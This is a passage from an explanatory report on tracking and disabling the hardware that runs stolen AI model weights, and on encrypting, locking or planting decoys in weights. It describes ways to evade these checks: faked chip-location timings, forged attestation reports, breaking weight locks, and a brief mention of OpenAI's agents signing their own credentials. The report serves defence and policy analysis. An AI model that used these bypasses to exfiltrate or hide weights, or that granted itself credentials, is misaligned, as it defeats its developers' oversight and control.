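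The owner would then have to send prompts to the models, and doing so without the operator's permission may be illegal in some countries. Testing could also use up the secret prompts. If each prompt works only once and each test takes 100, the 24,576 pairs that Nasery and colleagues planted would be enough to test 245 of the 175,000 servers. The owner could reuse prompts on servers whose operators seem unlikely to notice, but this would risk warning the real thief.

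A thief who runs the model on a private network avoids all of this, because the machines don't respond to scanners and outsiders can't send them prompts. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model for years to write code or read intercepted messages without offering it to anyone else.

Some of the model's text may still reach outsiders, for example in fraudulent emails or a published article. If the weights contained a watermark like the one Christ and colleagues designed, the owner could identify the model from a large enough sample of that text. But the owner would first have to guess which texts to examine, and a match would not reveal where the machines running the model are.

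## Finding and stopping the hardware a stolen model runs on

A thief who keeps a stolen model on a private network still needs machines to run it. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and only a few companies make the most powerful ones. Researchers and governments have proposed ways to locate AI chips, monitor what they compute and switch them off, mostly to enforce export controls or limits on training. How much these methods would help an owner whose weights have leaked depends on how many chips the thief needs.

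### The smallest machine that will do

Rounding each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, gives these figures for a model with one trillion parameters:

- 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB
- 500 GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 6.25, so seven chips

A 500 GB model fits on seven 80 GB chips, such as Nvidia's H100, with 60 GB left for working memory, which stores data about each conversation. Servers commonly have eight of these chips, and one such server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Newer chips have more memory, so three of Nvidia's B200s could hold the same model. Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.5 TB and would need 19 H100s.

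A thief who can accept slow output may not need AI chips. In January 2025 the engineer Matthew Carrigan described a $6,000 machine with ordinary processors and 768 GB of memory. It ran DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 model at 6 to 8 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads.

An eight-chip server is much faster because it can work on many requests at once. Suppose it produces 5,000 tokens a second in total, a plausible figure that varies a lot with the model and the software. In a day it would produce 432 million tokens, so more than 800 intelligence analysts could use half a million each. A public service with 10 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would need far more machines:

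- 10,000,000 × 10,000 = 100 billion tokens a day
- 100 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 million tokens a second
- 1.16 million ÷ 5,000 ≈ 231 servers, or about 1,850 chips

Retraining all the weights takes more memory than running the model, because the usual method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to 16 TB, or at least 200 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Lighter methods such as LoRA need far fewer chips.

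| Use of the stolen model | 80 GB chips | Power | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private copy | 7 or 8 | About 10 kW | Probably nobody outside |
| Retraining all the weights | At least 200 | About 250 kW | The cloud provider or landlord |
| A service for 10 million users | About 1,850 | About 2.3 MW | The electricity supplier and the users |
| Training a successor from scratch | Tens of thousands | 25 MW or more | Chip makers, power companies and governments |

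A 2-megawatt data centre running a stolen model looks like any other of its size, so noticing a large customer is not enough to tell whether that customer is a thief. A government that steals a model also very likely owns a few thousand suitable chips already.

### Placing a chip by the speed of light

GPS is a poor way to find a chip whose owner wants to hide it. Satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore favours measuring how long a chip's reply takes to arrive. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents the owner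 from replaying an old answer.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In one millisecond a signal can go 100 km out and 100 km back, so a signed reply within that time places the chip within about 100 km of the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or it may be nearby and the signal took an indirect route. In one of IAPS's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km.

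Export officials usually need to know only which country a chip is in. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther. A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in either place.

An owner can delay a reply but can't send it faster than light. Officials could therefore treat every late reply as a failure. To account for radio links, which are faster than fibre, they would have to allow for 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. From trials with real network delays, IAPS estimated that a rule this strict might fail chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time. A looser rule, based on normal internet speeds, would pass more of these chips, but a smuggler could then make a distant chip seem closer by leasing dark fibre,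 which is spare optical cable without the usual congestion and detours.

Someone who controls the landmarks can falsify the timings directly. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. If the chip works out its own location, a smuggler can surround it with fake landmarks inside a private data centre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a practitioner who recommends that the chip accept only authenticated measurements.

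### Field tests

The best published results come from rented chips. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices run by volunteers, to check where cloud providers kept their machines. For a B200, 169 devices got a reply. One reported a delay too short to be physically possible from its registered location, which was probably wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. The nearest device measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km from it.

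An older V100 chip had fewer devices nearby, and the same method could place it only within 270 km of its declared site. An earlier run on a machine in Sofia used 30 fixed measuring points. The tightest limit was a circle of radius 3,168 km, so the test could rule out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

These measurements locate the computer that answers, but that computer might forward the work to a chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by also recording tiny differences in how quickly parts of the chip reach its memory, which act as a fingerprint. Over six hours at full load, one chip's pattern hardly changed. But if the pattern is always the same, a cheat could record it once and replay it from another machine.

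*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a test that prevents replay and is meant to work without relying on the chip's secret key, which someone with laboratory equipment might extract and put in a decoy. The test program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they finish, and a new random number from the landmark changes the race each time. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its results for many secret numbers.

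In a trial with 24 H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet ruled out that someone could speed up or simulate the test.

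All these methods need a chip that is switched on and connected, so they get no reply from chips on a thief's private network. A missing reply is useful evidence only if somebody has registered the chip and expects it to respond. IAPS therefore suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips. Comparing replies against the register would reveal any chip that had stopped responding, although it might only be broken or in storage.

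Officials could also ask for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner has secretly moved 100 of 1,000 chips and officials ask for 20, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about 88%:

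1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On the two newest generations of chips, a signed attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine. The software estimates the chips' location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*).

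Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first, so smugglers could leave it out, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly started requiring it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

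On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool from some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States, and promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That figure does not show whether the tool has caught anyone. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how auditors would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid.

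The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, so the measure was not law.

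According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), companies could comply with the law through site inspections or sworn statements instead of delay measurements, though these alternatives would leave more room for cheating.

The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, objects that the industry wants proof that tracking works on a global scale before anyone may deploy it that widely. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year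 for the landmarks, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

### Smuggled chips and what comes back

Estimates of how many chips smugglers move vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, mapped routes through universities and Southeast Asian ports. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS identified transactions worth $13.4 million, a total that includes only the deals investigators could document and doesn't estimate the whole trade.

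Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that any such diversion was happening. A lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said Huang acknowledged to members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had reached China, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. Infobae reports that Nvidia had told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion authorities had found was tiny compared with China's existing computing capacity.

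That comparison is reasonable for stolen weights, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in it. Even the think tank's lowest figure, 10,000 chips, would be enough to run more than 1,400 copies of the trillion-parameter model. A Chinese government agency with a stolen model could also use legally imported or Chinese-made chips.

American prosecutors described one of the better-documented chip-smuggling cases in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide the contents and destination. At around $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips. The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash, about a third of the chips' value. Because some of that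 was cash, they presumably recovered less than a third of the chips.

In a larger case, prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged trick that nuclear inspectors would recognize. After shipping the real servers to China, the group allegedly set up non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers for an inspection. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who switches on a few machines and requests a signed reply from the chips would probably detect the replicas, which reading the labels alone would not reveal.

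Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought $4.6 billion worth of hardware, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore over suspected diversion. It denies wrongdoing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. If the count was as thorough as Huang suggests, it is good evidence of where the chips were at the time, but it doesn't show who was using them over the internet.

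Investigators who seize chips may also find stolen weights on disks in the same servers. They would then need to wipe those disks, perhaps with a proof of secure erasure.

### What a cloud provider can see

A thief can also rent chips, in which case the provider knows where they are and can learn something about the work without reading the customer's files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that providers already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. These show how much compute a job consumes and can probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. During training, many chips exchange results at regular intervals for weeks, whereas the load on a chatbot rises and falls with its users.

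There is little evidence on how accurately software can sort jobs this way. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop methods for the relevant jobs, but they listed resistance to evasion as an open problem. In 2022, researchers at MIT published measurements from more than 3,000 labelled jobs on a computing cluster, and fairly simple programs could usually tell which type of neural network a job was training. Those jobs were small, and nobody was trying to disguise them. If a provider ran 100,000 jobs a month, a program that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

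Even a perfect program could not recognise stolen weights from the load on the chips, because a stolen model produces about the same load as a legitimate model of the same design. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the weights or the model's answers. Heim and colleagues note that providers can't verify more detailed properties, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

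Measuring the amount of compute is easier. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

compute = peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

For eight chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of peak speed for 30 days:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 8 ≈ 8.3 × 10²¹ operations

The American executive order that Heim and colleagues use as their main example set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold can help detect someone training a new leading model, but it is about 12,000 times the number of operations one eight-chip server performs in a month.

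### Checking the customer

Providers may have more success if they check who their customers are. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies selling AI chips collect the names of a buyer's owners and directors, the address where the chips will run and the intended use, then compare these with sanctions lists and company registers. Cloud providers could make similar checks. For example, a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips would warrant further investigation.

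A well-funded thief could set up or buy a company with a plausible reason to use that much compute, or split the work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. Identity checks also do little against LLMjacking, because the hijacked account belongs to a real customer who has already passed them. The espionage group that Google suspects of running its own models in clouds it had breached would not have needed to open an account.

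The records are still useful once investigators have a lead. If a stolen model is found behind a public service, the service's address may identify a cloud provider, which can tell investigators who pays for the machines. The provider can then stop the job and preserve the disks. This depends on the provider's cooperation, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers may move to countries with weaker rules.

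Until recently, a company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent the same chip abroad. A Commerce Department rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Eastland describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from groups of chips large enough to train advanced models. According to CBS News, Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

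The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to run a stolen model for millions of customers on rented chips. It will probably make little difference to someone who needs only eight chips, or who rents through a front company that doesn't appear to be Chinese.

### Chips that keep a record of their work

Providers' records are no help if the provider is working with the thief. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed having chips store evidence for inspectors, so that governments could check that nobody was breaking agreed rules on training large models.

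Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to explain each snapshot. They would check the explanation by repeating part of the training to see whether it produced the same weights. A snapshot that the developer could not explain would point to an undeclared training run. Hashes of the snapshots and records would keep the developer's secrets from the inspectors for most of the process.

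Sampling works well for finding large training runs, but is less practical for finding a stolen model running on a few chips. By the IAEA's formula for finding dummy items, if 1,000 of 10,000 chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors would need to check only about 23 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that did. If only seven of the 10,000 were running a stolen model, inspectors would have to check about 2,800 for the same chance.

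Shavit says the system is not intended for stolen models. Once a model exists, someone can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards, which the system deliberately does not monitor, to protect people's privacy. Adapting the system to detect theft would also conflict with secrecy. If the thief had rounded the weights, a hash of a snapshot would no longer match the owner's file, so the owner or a neutral examiner would have to see the snapshot itself, along with every honest customer's snapshots.

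Later designs rely less on the chip's ordinary software and on inspections after the event. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor, physically protected against tampering, that could check rules while the chip is working and confirm that the chip was in a permitted area without revealing exactly where. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if such a processor were strong enough, governments wouldn't need to know the chip's location, because the chip would follow the same rules everywhere.

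*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent layers of verification, including separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, so that a flaw in the chips would not defeat the whole system. Of these sources, a whistleblower might be the only one able to reveal a single server in a locked room.

### Switching chips off

Locating a stolen chip does not stop it from running. Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable chips, and Infobae reports that the Chip Security Act would not provide a way to do so either.

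Mobile phones offer a precedent for disabling hardware remotely. Networks can refuse service to any phone whose identity number is on a list of stolen phones. This works because a phone is of little use without a network. But an AI chip can run a stolen model without any outside connection, so a command to switch it off might never arrive.

AI chips could be designed to require a licence, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, and to stop or slow down when it expired. A thief could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but that would also prevent the licence from being renewed. With 30-day licences, a stolen chip would work normally for at most 30 days after the issuer refused to renew its licence. The chip would need a clock or usage counter that its owner couldn't turn back.

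In 2025, Foster planned a bill to stop chips without a valid export licence from starting up, according to Reuters. Infobae reports that he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting.

Nvidia objected to such ideas in August 2025, a week after the Chinese government summoned the company to discuss American proposals for tracking chips. It said that kill switches and built-in backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal security checks, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology (BusinessLIVE, *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors*, 2025).

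The Clipper chip, an example well known to security researchers, supports this worry. In 1993 the American government promoted the chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities obtain the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and still use the encryption. The chip therefore created a risk for honest users without reliably giving investigators access to calls.

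Supporters reply that location checks don't require a backdoor. IAPS describes a system in which owners prove roughly where their chips are, and nobody can inspect the chips against the owner's will. A licence system could also be made public and work without giving the issuer access to customers' data. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act avoided kill switches and ruled out features that weakened security or disabled chips without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

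These replies deal well with the objection to location checks, but less well with the objection to licences. Whoever held the signing key for the licences would have power over a very large number of chips. An intruder who obtained that key, as OpenAI's agents obtained one on the company's network, could renew the licences of smuggled chips. An attack that disabled the licensing service for long enough would stop the chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those used by thieves. Longer licences would reduce the danger from such an outage but also give thieves more time.

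A thief can run stolen weights on properly licensed chips. The issuer would have no reason to refuse to renew the licence unless someone had already discovered what the chips were running. The developer could instead tie the weights to particular chips, but would have to do so before the theft.

Millions of AI chips are already in use without any such licence. A software update might add one to some of them, but a thief could refuse the update or try to restore an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 seems to have some protection against restoring older versions, but that this protection is probably not secure enough and new chips may be necessary. Replacing the old chips would take years, and seven of them are enough to run the trillion-parameter model.

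## Designs that make stolen weights unusable or make them report back

An owner who prepares in advance can make a stolen file harder to use or make it reveal the thief. Companies already encrypt weights and release the key only to approved machines. Nvidia has demonstrated decoy model files that raise an alarm when someone loads them. Weights that work properly only on a particular chip still exist only in laboratory experiments.

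### Encrypted weights and the key server

Encryption scrambles a file with a secret number called a key, and the same key is needed to unscramble it. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, so a thief who has only the encrypted file cannot find the right one by trying them all. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both in storage and while they travel between machines.

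A machine normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. If the key is on the same server as the encrypted file, an intruder who takes over the server gets both. Homomorphic encryption avoids decryption by calculating directly with encrypted numbers, but it takes so much computation that it is hardly usable in practice, according to *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

Confidential computing is meant to keep stolen weights from being used. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. A separate server holds the key that decrypts the weights and sends it only to a protected area that has passed an attestation check.

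Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains how the check works. Nvidia builds a private signing key into each AI chip during manufacture. When a server starts up, the AI chip and the main processor each produce a signed report on their hardware and loaded software. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the reports with approved values. If both checks pass, the server can receive the key to the weights.

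The reports identify software by its hash. If an intruder adds even one line to the approved software, the hash no longer matches and the key server does not send the key.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design that lets one company run another company's model without ever holding the decryption key. The model's owner sets the conditions for releasing the key. An administrator who copied the files from a disk would get only encrypted weights. Such a design might have prevented the miqu leak, in which an employee of one of Mistral's customers passed on a readable copy.

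### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which the company was developing with the security firm Pattern Labs. Its central part is a small program called the loader, which runs on its own isolated virtual machine. A security chip records a hash of each stage of that machine's startup. The key server checks the hashes and releases the key, and the loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

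A customer's request then goes through these steps:

1. The request arrives at Anthropic in encrypted form.
2. A server decrypts it, turns the text into tokens and encrypts it again.
3. A second server, which manages the work of running the model, passes the encrypted request to the loader without being able to read it.
4. The loader decrypts the request and sends it to the AI chips, which calculate the answer.
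5. The loader encrypts the answer and sends it back through the first server to the customer.

The weights never leave the loader's side of the system. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed the code, so engineers can change the rest of the software often without putting the weights at risk.

Anthropic described this as early work and made no promise about when or how it would use the design. Not all AI chips could share encrypted memory with the main processor, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and keep virtual machines separate.

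### Withholding or replacing the key

If a thief copies an encrypted file to another machine, the key server has no reason to approve that machine, and the file stays unreadable. The thief may come back for the key, though. The owner can prepare for this by encrypting its own copies with a new key and destroying the old one. At 2 gigabytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take a little over eight minutes:

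1,000 gigabytes ÷ 2 gigabytes per second = 500 seconds

Replacing the encryption key after a theft has no effect on the stolen file, which still opens with the old key. Replacement therefore works only if the thief does not have the old key and the owner destroys every copy of it, including backups. Many storage systems encrypt the file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Replacing only the second key is quicker, but it does not help against a thief who has already copied the first.

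Withholding the key also doesn't stop a machine already running the model. Nvidia says the attestation check typically happens once, at start-up. After that, the decrypted weights stay in protected memory until someone shuts the machine down.

Designs that withhold the decryption key don't help if the thief takes weights that are already decrypted. Decrypted copies can exist wherever staff train, test or convert a model. In *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry group on defending AI laboratories against states, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

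An intruder might also get the weights out through approved software. Nvidia says its design does not protect against flaws in the code that runs the model or a compromised administrator of the key server. OpenAI's agents learned to sign their own credentials, and an intruder who could similarly sign new programs for Anthropic's loader might make the loader send the weights out.

Developers therefore need other barriers around the systems that hold readable weights. Anthropic limits how much data can leave these systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights.

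### What companies use in 2026

Nvidia's H100 chip supports confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the chip encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor, but not data in its own memory or on the direct links between H100s. The newer Blackwell chips also protect the weights in memory and on these links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

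The protection slows models only slightly. When Nvidia tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its B300 chips, turning the protection on reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, with an average of just under 4% across 14 settings. Only two of those settings reached the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia advertises.

Cloud companies now sell confidential computing on AI chips. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google Cloud was offering a preview of confidential computing on one type of Blackwell chip. Google's service for sharing sensitive data between organisations already supported the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, as a full product. It also let customers have Intel, instead of Google, check the attestation before releasing a key. Apple uses confidential computing on Blackwell chips in Google's cloud for its own private AI service.

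The AI company Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that anyone with privileged access to the machine sees only encrypted data. Like Apple and Google, Cohere presents this mainly as protection for customers' prompts. The hardware behind the service can also protect weights, but only if the company keeps them encrypted in storage and controls who gets the key.

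Google has gone further by placing its own leading model on machines that it doesn't own. Cirrascale (2026), a cloud company, announced in April that customers could run Gemini in its data centres. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that customers could also install an eight-chip machine that runs the model on their own premises, without an internet connection. The machine keeps the weights only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that if someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and marks itself as violated, and must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

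These details come from a company that sells the product. If the machine works as Driggers describes, a thief who unplugs it and carries it away gets no model. A customer who sets off the tamper protection by accident would also be unable to use the machine until someone resolved the problem.

Less is known about how far the leading laboratories use attestation to protect weights in their own data centres. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, but not confidential inference. Anthropic may have deployed it anyway, since the company said in 2025 that it had more than 100 controls. The report also says no leading developer, including Anthropic, can yet withstand states that use chains of previously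 unknown software flaws.

### What the physical attacks showed

Confidential computing depends on chips keeping their signing keys secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they disclosed in 2025 on recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using second-hand parts, they spent less than $1,000 to build a device that observes data passing between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000.

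On Intel processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that let them sign false attestation reports. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a different computer, while running the work without any protection. If a key server accepted such a report, it could send a thief the key that decrypts the weights. The attack requires physical access to the machine.

Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that the technology was not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update could not fix the weakness in current processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware.

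Chuang and colleagues suggest sending keys only to processors that are known to be in secure places. Sakurai built a prototype in which the company that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number, and the key server checks that the number in the attestation report matches a certificate. A thief's own machine would fail this check even if it could produce false reports, because its signing key is tied to a different number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

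The certificate is only as reliable as the data centre's physical security. Sakurai's design doesn't cover an attacker who can physically reach the company's machines, such as a technician recruited by a foreign government. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay critical of the company, argues that weights are no more secure than the cloud provider that hosts them. Attestation was supposed to reduce that dependence on the provider, but the physical attacks restored much of it.

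A machine on a customer's premises is harder to defend in this way. VentureBeat writes that even someone who has the Gemini machine cannot get at the model. Chuang and colleagues did not report testing that machine, but their results are a good reason to test the claim independently.

### Weights that need a particular chip

Another approach is to change the weights so that the model gives useful answers only with a secret stored in a chip. The original weights never have to be on the machine, so a thief who reads its memory gets a damaged model. Li and colleagues assume that the thief can read every number in the file and still cannot use the model without the secret.

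The secret can come from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns these differences into a number, so the chip doesn't have to store a key. One scheme, for a small model that reads handwritten digits, uses each of the number's 256 bits to determine whether to swap two neighbouring columns in the tables of weights, and the right chip then reverses the swaps.

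Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, rebuilt this scheme and then broke it. Their model read 96.5% of digits correctly with the key and 58% without it, which is still far better than the 10% expected from guessing. A thief who had to try every key would face 2^256 possibilities. But each correct swap improves the model slightly, so Basak and colleagues could test the bits one at a time:

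256 bits × 2 possible values = 512 tests

With 5,000 labelled pictures, this took about seven minutes and raised accuracy to 93.5% without retraining. A safe lock must therefore give the thief no sign that an attempt is nearly right.

Li and colleagues designed a lock for language models with this problem in mind. It rearranges some of the weights in one early layer in groups of 16. The chip stores the matching order as a secret key and must put the numbers passing through that layer into that order. A single group can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Before locking the layer, the researchers mix the values together so that no small part of the key matters much more than the rest.

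The locking method was tested on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which scored between 54.6% and 65.2% on a multiple-choice exam before locking. Wrong keys made all four unusable. The best attack guessed the original order of the protected values, then gradually adjusted it until the locked model's answers resembled those of a working copy. It put up to 86% of the values in their original places with the shortest key and up to 38% with the longest.

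Each of these attacks ran for at most two hours on a single workstation, so they are weak evidence of what a government could do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked layer. The lock also needs an extra circuit in the AI chip, which they have designed, but chips already in use don't have it.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, describe a method for phones and other small devices that needs no special AI chip, although it assumes that the device has secure storage for keys. They split each table of weights, W, into two parts:

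W = W̃ + L

Here L contains the few strongest patterns in the table and W̃ contains everything else. The device stores W̃ openly, but recovering L's contribution requires the protected keys. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the four strongest patterns fit into about 32,800 numbers, or 0.2% of the table's size.

Losing that 0.2% ruins the model. Ahn and colleagues tested the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a score for how well its pictures match their captions. The score was 0.267 with the keys and 0.118 without them. They then retrained the damaged model as a thief might:

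| Examples used for retraining | Caption score | Share of the lost score restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.137 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 76% |

Ahn and colleagues emphasise that the last score is still well below the original. But 100,000 captioned pictures are easy to collect, and a thief who can recover three-quarters of the lost score has a partly working model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. An older method gave weaker protection, since retraining on 1,000 examples fully restored the model's score. LoREnc also made Meta's Llama 3 unusable without the keys, but the retraining results cover only the image model.

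A lock can also interfere with the owner's work. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that fine-tuning weakens many existing locks because it changes the weights. It proposes a lock that survives fine-tuning by authorised users and keeps accuracy near guessing level for everyone else, but it leaves large language models to future work.

A developer with thousands of chips would also have to decide whether they should all hold the same secret. If they did, a thief who extracted it from one chip could use the model anywhere. If each chip had its own secret, the developer would need a separate version of the weights for each chip, and another whenever a chip failed. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) concludes that there is still no way to tie a model to one device on ordinary, unmodified hardware.

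### Decoy model files

In computer security, a canary is a decoy that no honest user has a reason to touch, such as a false password left in a file. If somebody uses it, the owner knows there is probably an intruder. Nvidia's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* shows how to make one from a model.

The method uses Pickle, a Python file format that can store instructions as well as data. The computer carries out the instructions when it loads the file. Nvidia's researchers added an instruction to look up an internet address that exists only for that decoy. The security company Thinkst runs the server that answers the lookup and alerts the owner. The model still works normally, so the person loading it may notice nothing.

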